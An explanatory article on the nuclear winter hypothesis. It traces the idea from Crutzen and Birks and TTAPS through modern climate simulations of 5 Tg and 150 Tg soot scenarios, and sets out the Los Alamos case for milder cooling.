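# Nuclear winter and human extinction: the climate models, the evidence from real fires and eruptions, and whether a nuclear war could end the species

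## What nuclear winter is and how it would come about

Nuclear winter is a long period of worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The explosions alone would have little effect on the climate. According to the hypothesis, they would set cities on fire, and the fires would release large amounts of soot, the fine, dark, light-absorbing carbon left by incomplete burning. Some of that soot would rise above the height at which rain can wash it out, spread around the globe and block sunlight for years. The ground would cool and crops would fail, even in countries that had no part in the war.

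Scientists have argued about nuclear winter since the early 1980s, and people often confuse two disputes. The first is about how much soot would reach the atmosphere and how cold the surface would become. The second is about whether such cold would kill everyone or would wreck civilisation but leave survivors. Someone can accept the climate models with the most severe cooling and still expect humanity to survive.

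### Where the idea came from

Worry that nuclear bombs could affect the weather is older than the term "nuclear winter". The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), traces it to the 1950s, when the US Weather Bureau, in a little-known study, considered it conceivable that dust from a nuclear war could start an ice age. In 1975, a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke of a war to those of a large volcanic eruption, which might cool the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two, and judged the likely effect to be within normal climate variation.

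Researchers came to focus on smoke partly by accident. In the autumn of 1981 the Swedish journal *Ambio* invited Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, to write about how a nuclear war would affect the global environment. He brought in the American chemist John Birks. According to *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)* (Fishman, Birks and colleagues, 2023), the two men meant to update older estimates of damage to the ozone layer, but their model showed no damage. Most modern warheads yield less than a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT), and their fireballs don't reach the ozone layer. The nitrogen oxides they create stay lower down, where they help to make smog, so Crutzen and Birks asked whether the war would produce a deadly smog. Smog needs sunlight to form, so they had to work out how much would get through the smoke from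 the fires, and in the worst case it was about 1%.

In *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* (1982), which Crutzen and Brauch (2016) reprint in full in *Paul J. Crutzen*, Crutzen and Birks based their estimate mainly on smoke from forest fires. They assumed that a million square kilometres of woodland, roughly the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together, would burn over two months and give off 200 to 400 teragrams of smoke. A teragram (Tg) is a million metric tons. Ordinary smoke stays in the air for only five to ten days, so between a twelfth and a sixth of the total would be in the air at any one time. Spread across half of the Northern Hemisphere, that is 0.1 to 0.5 grams above each square metre, which they calculated would cut summer noon sunlight by a factor of between 2 and 150.

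They did not estimate the smoke from cities because they lacked the information, though they thought it might matter enormously. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984) included urban and industrial fires in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires* and estimated more than 100 Tg of black smoke. Richard Turco and four colleagues had already made the first calculation of the resulting cold in 1983, and Turco had named it "nuclear winter".

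The 1982 paper described darkness that would last for weeks. Under the current hypothesis, the effects would last for years, almost entirely because the smoke would rise higher.

### The weapons that exist now

The world has far fewer nuclear warheads than it had when Crutzen and Birks wrote. The number peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates the total for January 2026 at 12,187. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and the rest await dismantling. About 4,012 are on missiles or at aircraft bases, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The United States and Russia hold around 83% of the warheads in military stockpiles, while India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Military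 stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The smoke from a nuclear war would depend on the targets as well as the number of warheads, because a missile silo in open country has much less around it to burn than a city. A government also might not fire its whole arsenal. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, a National Academies committee proposed three scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single detonation. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and did not estimate the amount of smoke for any scenario. Climate modellers have mostly assumed 5 Tg of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States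 and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still used both amounts.

### From the detonation to the soot

A nuclear explosion starts fires in two ways. Its flash of heat can ignite dry material kilometres away, unless a hill, a wall or thick haze blocks it. The blast wave that follows can blow out some of the flames, but it also breaks open buildings and vehicles and starts more fires in the wreckage. According to the National Academies committee, nobody has a good understanding of how these effects balance or how well a flattened city burns compared with a standing one.

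Where fuel is dense, ignitions are many and the wind is light, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire under a single rising column that sucks in strong winds from all sides. In a stronger wind, or with less to burn, they are more likely to advance as a moving front, which firefighters call a conflagration. The outcome depends on wind speed and matters a great deal for the climate, because a firestorm lifts its smoke much higher (*Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, 2020, drawing on bomb-effects research going back to the 1970s).

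The forest smoke in the 1982 calculation was about 55% tar, 25% soot and 20% ash. These proportions matter because soot accounts for most of the sunlight that the smoke absorbs.

### Why rain clears the lower air and not the upper

The troposphere, the layer of air we live in, reaches a height of 8 to 18 kilometres, depending on latitude. It is warmest at the bottom, and this warm air rises, cools, and drops its moisture as rain. The rain carries particles down with it, so smoke in this layer lasts only days to weeks.

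Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Temperature there rises with height because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light and heats the air, so air that drifts upward becomes colder and denser than its surroundings and sinks back. With so little vertical mixing and hardly any water vapour, the stratosphere has no rain clouds to wash the soot out. The soot leaves mainly by settling and through a slow circulation that rises in the tropics, descends towards the poles and takes about three years to turn over.

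A fire can carry smoke directly into the stratosphere if its heat builds a pyrocumulonimbus, a thundercloud that the fire itself creates. Smoke that stops somewhat lower can still rise by what researchers call self-lofting. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which expands, becomes lighter than the air beside it and rises, taking the soot along. The next day the sun heats it again. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) reports that a cloud of wildfire smoke climbed to 35 kilometres this way. Smoke from a nuclear war could do the same only if rain didn't wash it out before the sun had time to heat it.

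Volcanic particles absorb much less sunlight than soot does. An eruption releases sulphur gases, which form tiny droplets in the stratosphere. The droplets are nearly transparent, so they mostly scatter light, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground as diffuse light. The share of intercepted light that a particle scatters rather than absorbs is called its single-scattering albedo, which is close to 1 for sulphur droplets and far lower for soot. A gram of soot therefore takes more energy away from the surface than a gram of volcanic haze, and it heats the surrounding air enough to make it rise.

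### The source term: five numbers multiplied together

Before anyone can run a climate model, they have to tell it how much smoke to start with, of what kind and at what height. Modellers call this input the source term. For the amount of soot, it is a product:

**soot in the stratosphere = burned area × fuel load × share burned × soot per unit of fuel × share reaching the stratosphere**

Fuel load is the mass of burnable material per square metre of ground. The first four factors come from a method that Wolfgang Seiler and Crutzen devised in 1980 for burning vegetation, and the National Academies committee suggested using it to find out why estimates for nuclear war disagree. The fifth factor converts the amount of soot produced into the amount that lasts.

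The forest figures of 1982 show how the sum works. A million square kilometres is 10^12 square metres. Crutzen and Birks put about 22 kilograms of dry plant matter on each, assumed that a quarter of it would burn, and took 75 grams of smoke per kilogram burned:

10^12 m² × 22 kg/m² × 0.25 × 0.075 ≈ 4.1 × 10^11 kg, or about 410 Tg of smoke.

If a quarter of the smoke is soot, that is roughly 100 Tg. A second estimate, based on emissions from American wildfires, gave only half as much smoke, so their range starts at 200 Tg of smoke. The fifth factor was effectively zero because they assumed all this smoke would clear as quickly as ordinary haze.

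Two careful estimates of the same forest fires differed by a factor of two, and cities are harder to estimate. In surveys of American housing alone, the fuel load ranged from 7.7 kilograms per square metre in the South to 23.3 in the Northeast.

Errors in a product multiply. If each of the five factors is twice its true value, the answer is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times too high, and if each is half its true value, the answer is 32 times too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so five errors of that size typically combine to a factor of about 5. But the errors may well not be independent. An analyst who pictures a dense, dry city on a calm day will raise several of the factors at once, and one who pictures concrete rubble in the rain will lower them. The two shares cannot go above 1, which limits how far they can raise the result but not how far they can lower it. The standard cases of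 5 Tg and 150 Tg are 30 times apart, so a twofold disagreement on every factor, all in the same direction, is enough to get from one to the other.

### How dark it would get

Simple arithmetic gives a first approximation of the dimming. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so 150 Tg of soot (1.5 × 10^14 grams) spread evenly above it would put about 0.29 grams over each square metre.

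How much light that stops depends on the area that each gram can shade. Crutzen and Birks used 4 to 9 square metres per gram for forest smoke. Take 6 as a round value for soot, and treat all the light it intercepts as absorbed. Multiplying the two gives the optical depth, the usual measure of how strongly a layer dims direct light:

optical depth = 6 m²/g × 0.29 g/m² ≈ 1.8

The share of light that gets through is e^(−optical depth), where e is about 2.718, so an optical depth of 1 lets through 37% of the light and an optical depth of 1.8 lets through 17%.

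| | 5 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Soot above each square metre | 0.0098 g | 0.29 g |
| Optical depth at 6 m²/g | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Light transmitted | 94% | 17% |
| Light transmitted at 4 m²/g | 96% | 31% |
| Light transmitted at 9 m²/g | 92% | 7% |

Thirty times as much soot blocks only about fourteen times as much light, because the first layers of soot have already blocked most of the light. A dispute over whether a war would produce 5 or 50 Tg of soot therefore matters much more than one over whether a great war would produce 100 or 150 Tg.

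These numbers are for a sun directly overhead. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its rays pass through twice as much soot, and the 17% drops to 3%. Real soot would also start out thick over the war zone and take time to spread. Its particles would clump together, which changes how much sunlight each gram blocks.

The soot would gradually thin out. Modellers describe the decline by its e-folding time, the time it takes for the soot aloft to fall to 37% of its earlier amount. After one e-folding time, 55 of the 150 Tg are left and about half of the sunlight gets through. After two, 20 Tg are left and almost 80% of the sunlight gets through. Whether this takes months or many years is one of the main differences between a bad season and a nuclear winter.

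### From dimming to cold and hunger

Soot in the stratosphere cools the planet's surface even though the soot itself is hot. It absorbs sunlight and warms the thin air far above the ground, and much of that heat escapes to space without reaching the surface. Meanwhile, the surface keeps radiating its own heat but receives less sunlight to replace it.

Land cools faster than the oceans, so the middle of a continent would cool most. *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* summarizes the models that find a severe effect. In these models, both hemispheres begin cooling within weeks, and the cooling is greatest two to three years after the war. Some researchers at US national laboratories dispute how severe it would be. Rainfall would change even sooner. The National Academies committee expects disruption of the water cycle within 10 to 14 days, because less water evaporates from a cooler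 surface.

Grain needs enough frost-free days and enough total warmth to ripen, and a summer a few degrees colder than average can leave it short of both. A single frost in the wrong week can also ruin a crop. Yields would fall in many countries at once, so countries would find it harder to make up for a bad harvest with imports, as they normally do. What happened to people would then depend on stored food, trade and what governments did. Every estimate of deaths is also uncertain because the amounts of soot and cooling are uncertain.

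### Famine, collapse and extinction

People often use the word "apocalypse" for three very different outcomes. A mass famine kills very large numbers of people, possibly billions. In a civilisational collapse, most of the world loses its states, industry and large-scale trade, but some people survive. Human extinction is the death of every human being, whether all at once or because the survivors later die out.

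The American Institute of Physics records that some critics of the 1975 panel thought smoke from firestorms might end the species. The later climate models that Weart cites imply the death of perhaps half of humanity. That would leave about four billion people, as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. If 99% died, there would still be about 80 million. A modern economy can fail while most of its people are alive, so collapse could come well before deaths reached either level, and it could then kill many more people. But hunger would cause extinction only if it killed everyone, including those fishing and farming in the mildest places left, or if the survivors were too few and too scattered to sustain a population.

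## The case for years of severe cooling

Scientists who expect a nuclear winter believe that a war between the United States and Russia would bring years colder than the last ice age, and that a hundred bombs of the size used on Hiroshima would chill the whole planet for a decade or more. The group is small, and two of its members, Owen Toon and Richard Turco, worked on the first calculation in 1983. Twenty-five years later they joined Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, to restate the case in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco 2008). The line "Nuclear Winter is Still a Danger" still appears on Robock's web page, *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, which has entries from 2026.

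The case for years of severe cooling rests on an estimate, largely Toon's, of how much soot burning cities would send into the upper air, and on simulations of what that soot would do to the climate. Each simulation described here takes the amount of soot as given.

### A single column of air

The 1983 paper *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues 1983) is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They linked three models. The first was a war scenario that supplied the explosions, smoke and dust. The second tracked the particles, and the third calculated the temperature at each height from the sunlight absorbed, the heat radiated away and the mixing of warm and cool air. They modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air 38 kilometres tall and assumed that smoke was spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere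 from the start.

The main case was a war of 5,000 megatons in 10,400 explosions. It produced about 225 Tg of smoke, more than half of it from suburbs. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) lists the assumptions for the suburban fires: 230,000 square kilometres catch fire, 15 kilograms of material burn on each square metre, and 3.6% of that rises as smoke.

2.3 × 10^11 m² × 15 kg/m² × 0.036 ≈ 1.2 × 10^11 kg, or about 124 Tg of smoke.

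*Nuclear winter*, a review of the evidence by Levi and Rothman (1985), reported that temperatures over land would fall by about 30°C within 20 days of a nuclear war and still be below normal a year later. The TTAPS paper reported that a range of large wars would reduce daylight to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C.

The most surprising result came from a much smaller war, in which 100 megatons fell on the centres of 100 cities and the land cooled about as sharply as in the main case. Levi and Rothman traced this to the team's assumptions. For the city attack, the TTAPS team had doubled both the fuel load and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and had more than doubled the smoke from each kilogram of fuel. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the main case's assumptions would have. The claim that 100 megatons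 could cause a nuclear winter therefore depended mostly on how much smoke the team assumed the fires would produce.

A column model needs little computing power, so the team could simulate several dozen different wars and follow the smoke and dust in fine vertical detail. But a single column has no winds to spread the smoke or bring in warmer air, and this one had no seasons. The best-known temperatures were also for a planet without oceans. When the team ran the column over water as well, they estimated that the real drop in temperature would be about 30% smaller in the middle of a continent and 70% smaller near a coast.

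Sagan also described errors that made the result too mild. The model assumed that rain would clear particles from the whole troposphere, although the upper part may be very dry. Hot smoke above a chilled surface would also stop the air from mixing, so particles would sink more slowly than in the model.

The most important omission turned out to be the rise of the smoke. The TTAPS team fixed the smoke's height, so most of it stayed in the troposphere and cleared within weeks. The dust, which the fireballs threw into the stratosphere, prolonged the cold. The nuclear winter predicted in 1983 was therefore extremely cold but fairly short, and Sagan expected temperatures to recover in "months to a few years".

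### Adding winds and a higher ceiling

A three-dimensional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the wind, temperature and rain in each. In such a model, smoke can heat the air and change the winds, which can in turn carry the smoke. One of the first such studies, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey and colleagues 1984), simulated a layer of smoke held over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks, thick enough to absorb about 95% of the light from an overhead sun. The interiors of continents dropped well below freezing within days, whatever the season. These early models still showed cooling, though generally less than TTAPS because they included the warming influence of the sea.

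They also showed that smoke could rise by absorbing sunlight. Levi and Rothman described a model run with 170 Tg of smoke, placed 2 to 5 kilometres up in July. After 20 days, ten times as much remained as in an otherwise identical run with a substance that absorbed no sunlight, because the smoke had risen above the rain.

In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) compared earlier models and reported that no three-dimensional model of the 1980s reached higher than 32 kilometres and that most runs covered only a few weeks. They argued that the low model tops had made the smoke's lifetime artificially short. Soot cannot rise past the top of a model, and the lower it stays in the stratosphere, the sooner it comes down.

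### 150 Tg over a working ocean

To test this, Robock and colleagues used ModelE, a NASA climate model that reaches 80 kilometres and includes a full ocean with currents. Over one week, starting on 15 May, they added 150 Tg of smoke above Russia and the 48 contiguous American states. The smoke went into the upper troposphere and lowest stratosphere, roughly 9 to 14 kilometres up, and they ran the model for ten years. They chose 150 Tg because it lay in the middle of an earlier published range of 20 to 290 Tg, and did not make a new estimate.

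In the simulation, the smoke rose into the upper stratosphere, where its e-folding time (the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount) was 4.6 years, compared with about one year for volcanic haze. At worst, the smoke blocked 100 of the roughly 160 watts of sunlight that normally reach each square metre of the Earth's surface on average. The planet cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C colder than normal after ten. At the depth of the last ice age, it was about 5°C colder. Total rain and snowfall decreased by about 45% worldwide. Summers were more than 20°C colder over large parts of North America and more than 30°C colder over much of Eurasia. In Ukraine, the nightly minimum stayed below freezing for over two years.

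A second run with 50 Tg of smoke, a third as much, gave about half the loss of sunlight and rain and slightly less than half the cooling. Robock and colleagues did not think temperatures in Iowa and Ukraine fell low enough in this run to count as "winter", though they called the effects severe and unprecedented. The smoke lasted a little longer than in the larger case because less of it was shaded by other smoke, so the sun could lift more of it.

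ModelE kept every particle at a radius of 0.1 micrometres, but real soot clumps together and falls faster. When the team tried particles three times as large, the e-folding time dropped only to 4.0 years, so they expected clumping to matter little.

### 5 Tg, followed for 26 years

The same group had also used ModelE to simulate a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al. 2007), the resulting 5 Tg of soot cooled the planet by 1.25°C for three to four years.

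In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the same war with a different model, WACCM4, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its atmosphere extends to an altitude of 140 kilometres, and it includes sea ice and an ocean 5.5 kilometres deep. They placed the 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan, in the same layer of air that Robock's team had used. They ran the 26-year simulation three times with different starting conditions and compared the results with three runs that had no soot.

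In WACCM4, rain washed out about 28% of the soot in the first months, leaving 3.6 Tg. ModelE had lost almost none, because its designers assumed that fresh soot repels water for about a day. But the soot that remained in WACCM4 lasted longer, with an e-folding time of 8.7 years, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Some of it rose to 50 or 60 kilometres within a month. The soot also slowed its own removal by heating the stratosphere and cooling the surface, which more than halved the speed of the rising tropical air in the circulation that carries soot out of the stratosphere.

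At first the surface absorbed about 8% less sunlight. The planet was 1.1°C colder in the first year, 1.6°C colder in the fifth, and still 1.1°C colder after a decade. Rainfall dropped by 6%, and later by as much as 9%. In the world's farming regions, the frost-free season was up to 40 days shorter for five years. The same heating of the stratosphere destroyed much of the ozone layer in the model.

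Mills and colleagues compared their results from WACCM4 with those from ModelE and SOCOL3. The maximum cooling was similar in all three models, but its duration varied far more. After ten years, 1.1 Tg of soot remained in WACCM4, 0.54 Tg in ModelE and at most 0.14 Tg in SOCOL3. A forecast of two or three cold years after a war of this size is therefore much better supported than one of two or three decades.

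The soot's long lifetime in the models also depended on its particles staying tiny. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven simulations of this war up to 2019, and only two of them included clumping of the soot particles.

### 150 Tg again, with particles that grow

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues simulated the larger war again, using WACCM4 and allowing the soot to form growing, irregular chains. They used the same dates, target areas and starting height as the 2007 ModelE run. Toon had estimated that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each could produce 180 Tg of soot. Coupe's team rounded this down to 150 Tg and described the scenario as close to a worst case.

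Some of the soot rose to about 80 kilometres. Within two years the average particle was more than ten times as wide as in ModelE. The larger particles fell faster, which shortened the e-folding time to 3.5 years. By the end of the tenth year less than 2 Tg of soot was left, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE.

Clumping shortened the nuclear winter without making it milder. For the first few years the larger clumps blocked more light per gram than ModelE's small particles did, and WACCM4 was 1 to 2°C colder than ModelE from the second year to the fifth. In both models only 30 to 40% of normal sunlight reached the ground during the first six months. (The rougher figure of 17% given earlier left out scattered light.)

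In the second summer after the war, average temperatures stayed below freezing as far south as northern Texas. The growing season shrank to less than 50 days in much of the American interior and less than 25 days everywhere in Russia. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing once in 730 days. Parts of Scandinavia, however, were warmer than usual in the first winter because stronger westerly winds carried mild Atlantic air northwards.

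| | Robock and colleagues | Mills and colleagues | Coupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot added | 150 Tg | 5 Tg | 150 Tg |
| Starting height | about 9–14 km | about 9–14 km | about 9–14 km |
| Peak global cooling | about 9°C | 1.6°C | about 9°C |
| Early loss of sunlight | 60–70% | about 8% | 60–70% |
| Greatest loss of rain and snow | about 47% | 9% | 58% |
| E-folding time | 4.6 years | 8.7 years | 3.5 years |
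| Cooling late in the run | 4°C after 10 years | 0.25–0.5°C after 20–23 years | 0.5–1°C after up to 15 years |

The close match between the two 150 Tg runs is harder to interpret than it looks, because they did not contain the same material. Robock's team had given their smoke the properties of a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust, which absorbs 2.0 square metres' worth of sunlight per gram. Coupe's team used pure black carbon, which absorbs about 5.5. Judged by absorption alone, the 150 Tg of 2007 was equivalent to only about 55 Tg of the soot used in 2019:

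150 Tg × 2.0 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55 Tg.

The two models still produced nearly the same cooling in the first year. Coupe and colleagues attribute many of the early similarities to the size of the disturbance. Once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, blacker smoke can't block much more. The match is good evidence that an enormous amount of smoke would cause extreme cold in either model, but weaker evidence that they would produce similar cooling from a moderate amount, where the blackness of the smoke makes more difference.

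### Why the oceans prolong the cold

After the sky clears, the surface stays cold because the sea has lost so much heat. The top 2.5 metres of the ocean can hold as much heat as all the air above it. In the 5 Tg simulation by Mills and colleagues, the water was at least half a degree colder down to a depth of 100 metres for 12 years, and at 1,000 metres it was still getting colder when the run ended. Sea ice also spread, by 10 to 25% at its peak in the Arctic and 20 to 75% in the Antarctic. This added to the cooling because ice reflects sunlight that open water would absorb. The soot's effect on sunlight had ended by about year 20, but the surface had not fully recovered by year 26.

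The soot would also change Pacific weather. Normally, trade winds blow westward along the equator and push warm water towards Asia. In an El Niño these winds weaken, and warm water and rain move east. Coupe and colleagues found a similar but much stronger shift in simulations with 150 Tg of soot. Asia cooled faster than the ocean, and the heavy, cold air over the continent drove winds eastward across the Pacific for almost a year. Rainfall more than doubled in parts of the eastern equatorial Pacific, while the Asian summer monsoon collapsed and did not return for at least seven years.

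*A Large, Sustained El Niño-Like Response To Nuclear Conflict* extended this work to six simulations, with 5 to 150 Tg of soot, and reported that the El Niño-like state could last nearly seven years. A natural El Niño usually lasts about a year. Coupe published the full study in 2021 and called the effect a "Nuclear Niño".

Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War*, estimated that after 150 Tg of soot, the sea surface would take decades to recover and the deep ocean hundreds of years, while Arctic sea ice could remain altered for thousands. The longest of these estimates extend far beyond the period anyone has simulated, so they are much less certain than the cooling of the first ten years.

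### A British model of a war in Ukraine

Nearly all of this work comes from a few connected American groups, and many of the runs share a model. Four of the seven 5 Tg simulations on Rutgers University's list used versions of WACCM. A fifth used an atmosphere derived from CAM4, the model WACCM4 is built on.

Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) provided an outside test in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, which used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. All four authors work at the University of Exeter, and none took part in the simulations described above. The simulated war involves a hundred 15-kiloton weapons and, according to the paper's abstract, releases 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. The Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. Rain and snow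 decrease by about 40% across mid-latitude croplands, and the belt of heavy tropical rain moves 2 to 6 degrees south. These effects last about six years, according to the university's summary.

The Exeter run is a valuable check on the climate calculation because a separately built model, run by different people, also produces a cooling of about a degree from 5 Tg of soot. It gives less support to the longest forecasts, since six years is far short of the quarter-century in the simulation by Mills and colleagues. The Exeter run also starts with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it doesn't test whether soot would get there. In the Mills simulation, rain removed more than a quarter of the soot on the way up.

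The amount of soot is not an independent estimate either. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* takes its main figures from a 2007 paper by Toon: 11 tonnes of burnable material per city dweller, and a loss of 20% of the soot to early rain. If 4% of the burned fuel became soot, all the towns in the border region together would yield 4.7 to 10 Tg. The Exeter team then assumed that 30 to 70% of this fuel lay within reach of the fires, which gave 1.4 to 7.1 Tg. They called 5 Tg plausible and acknowledged large uncertainties.

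On those figures, a war would have to burn at least half of everything combustible in the region's towns to produce 5 Tg of soot. Yet the same supplement's estimate of local fallout spaces the hundred explosions evenly across the border zone, with one small bomb for every 6,100 square kilometres and an average of 49 people per square kilometre. Bombs spread out like this would miss most of the towns. The soot estimate therefore requires a deliberate attack on cities rather than a war fought along a front line.

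Agreement between climate models cannot settle questions like these, because researchers set the soot input before running the models. Robock and colleagues named the total amount of smoke as the greatest uncertainty in their results. Coupe and colleagues thought the greatest uncertainty was the number, size and targets of the weapons, and that no amount of research could reduce it.

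## The case for mild cooling, and the case that nobody can yet say

Some scientists who doubt the forecast of severe cold have calculated the effect and think it would be small or brief. Others think nobody can calculate it yet, because scientists know too little about how cities burn.

### The "nuclear autumn" of 1986

Two of the early doubters, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, had helped to run the 1984 simulation in which smoke pushed the interiors of continents below freezing within days. Two years later, Thompson and Schneider (1986) wrote in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that the cooling would probably be milder, in line with the three-dimensional models of the time. The expected weather was more like autumn than winter, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

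Autumn-like temperatures in July would still ruin a harvest. The reappraisal is good evidence against the temperatures published in 1983, but weak evidence about the years after a war, because its models covered only short periods and did not extend high enough into the atmosphere. According to Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, longer simulations in the early 1990s still produced average cooling of 10 to 20°C over land.

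The physicist Russell Seitz was much harsher. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a 1986 *Wall Street Journal* article, he declared the theory dead and grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He opened with Sagan's statement that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others, and used it against Sagan. In a 2016 blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, Seitz cited George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember.

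Seitz also pointed out that the original forecast was for about −25°C on the continents, while Robock's later work gave a global drop of less than ten degrees. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Robock's is an average over the whole planet, most of which is ocean. In his simulation with 150 Tg of soot, summers over much of Eurasia were more than 30°C colder than normal. Seitz's criticism is stronger against the 1983 claim that 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter, which assumed that city centres would produce unusually large amounts of smoke.

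### From fireball to climate at Los Alamos

The modern case for mild cooling rests mainly on *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), a study by Jon Reisner and eight colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They modeled the same war that Robock and Mills had simulated, in which India and Pakistan use a hundred 15-kiloton bombs. The earlier teams had chosen the amount of soot and its starting height, in the upper troposphere. The Los Alamos team tried to calculate both, using a chain of models that ran from the fireball to the world's climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, describes their method.

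The simulation began with a bomb exploding 324 metres above the ground and followed the fireball as it grew and rose. The cloud's average height reached about 13 kilometres after three and a half minutes and then began to level off, roughly as older weapons manuals predict for a bomb of that size.

The team simulated the fire with HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a Los Alamos model that combines air flow with burning. The target was a generic suburb of Atlanta, in a square 10 kilometres on each side. Los Alamos chose it because it had data on the buildings and vegetation there and, as a weapons laboratory, was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. The simulation started fires at 400,000 points, and these merged into one mass fire with strong winds blowing inward. The team did not model the chemistry of burning, but assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot.

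In the fire simulation, air over the target at first rose at about 100 metres per second, but most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres. The team took the soot's height at one-minute intervals over 11 minutes of the simulation. The hundred bombs together produced about 3.7 Tg of soot.

Finally, they put this soot into the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice together. Mills and colleagues had used the same system, with WACCM4 as its atmosphere. Rain removed 78% of the low-lying soot within two months. If the whole 3.7 Tg had shrunk by that share, the remainder would have been

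3.7 Tg × (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.8 Tg.

The true remainder would be somewhat larger, because soot that started higher up was less likely to be washed out by rain. But in the simulation by Mills and colleagues, 3.6 Tg remained after the early rain, and 60 to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within the first couple of weeks.

The soot that survived in the Los Alamos simulation also disappeared sooner, with an e-folding time of 4.2 years, compared with 8.4 years when the team started the same model with the Mills distribution of soot. A thinner soot layer heats the stratosphere less, so it probably does less to slow the circulation that carries soot back down.

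None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Global temperature was outside its normal range for only the first few years, and sunlight at the surface was outside its normal range for about five years. The temperature changes were concentrated in the high Arctic, far from most farmland.

The Los Alamos team's run with the Mills distribution, which placed 5 Tg of soot 9 to 13 kilometres up, also served as a check. It produced cooling similar to that in the earlier studies, so the two groups agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high in the air. Their soot totals, 3.7 and 5 Tg, are not far apart. Most of the disagreement is about how high the soot starts.

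The best argument for mild cooling comes from the Los Alamos simulations. Forecasts of severe cooling depend on soot rising too high for rain to wash it out, and the Los Alamos team simulated that rise, while earlier teams had assumed it. The team also made some choices that exaggerated the danger. For example, it treated all the burned carbon as soot, which it later estimated had overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

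### How far the Los Alamos result reaches

Other choices pushed the answer down, and one could have pushed it either way.

| Choice in the Los Alamos fire simulation | Likely effect on the soot reaching great height |
|---|---|
| All burned carbon becomes soot | Too much |
| Buildings do not collapse into rubble | Too much |
| A suburb stands in for dense cities | Too little |
| No fires from broken gas lines | Too little |
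| Dry, stable air, with no clouds forming in the plume | Unclear: clouds can lift soot or rain it out |

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the suburb held too little fuel for a firestorm and that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the wartime fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in South Asian cities built mostly of concrete, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper air comes off early in a fire. They agreed that the effect of clouds in the plume needed more research.

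The scale of the war matters too. The 2018 study simulates a war with a hundred small bombs, not one between the United States and Russia. Hess reports that Reisner put the minimum for a significant climate effect at 50 to 100 attacked cities within a region, a number that a war between the two largest nuclear powers could easily pass. Reisner's simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago also produced no firestorm, which suggests that bigger bombs alone would not change the result. Still, the study's finding of mild cooling cannot be extended to a war with dozens of times as many warheads.

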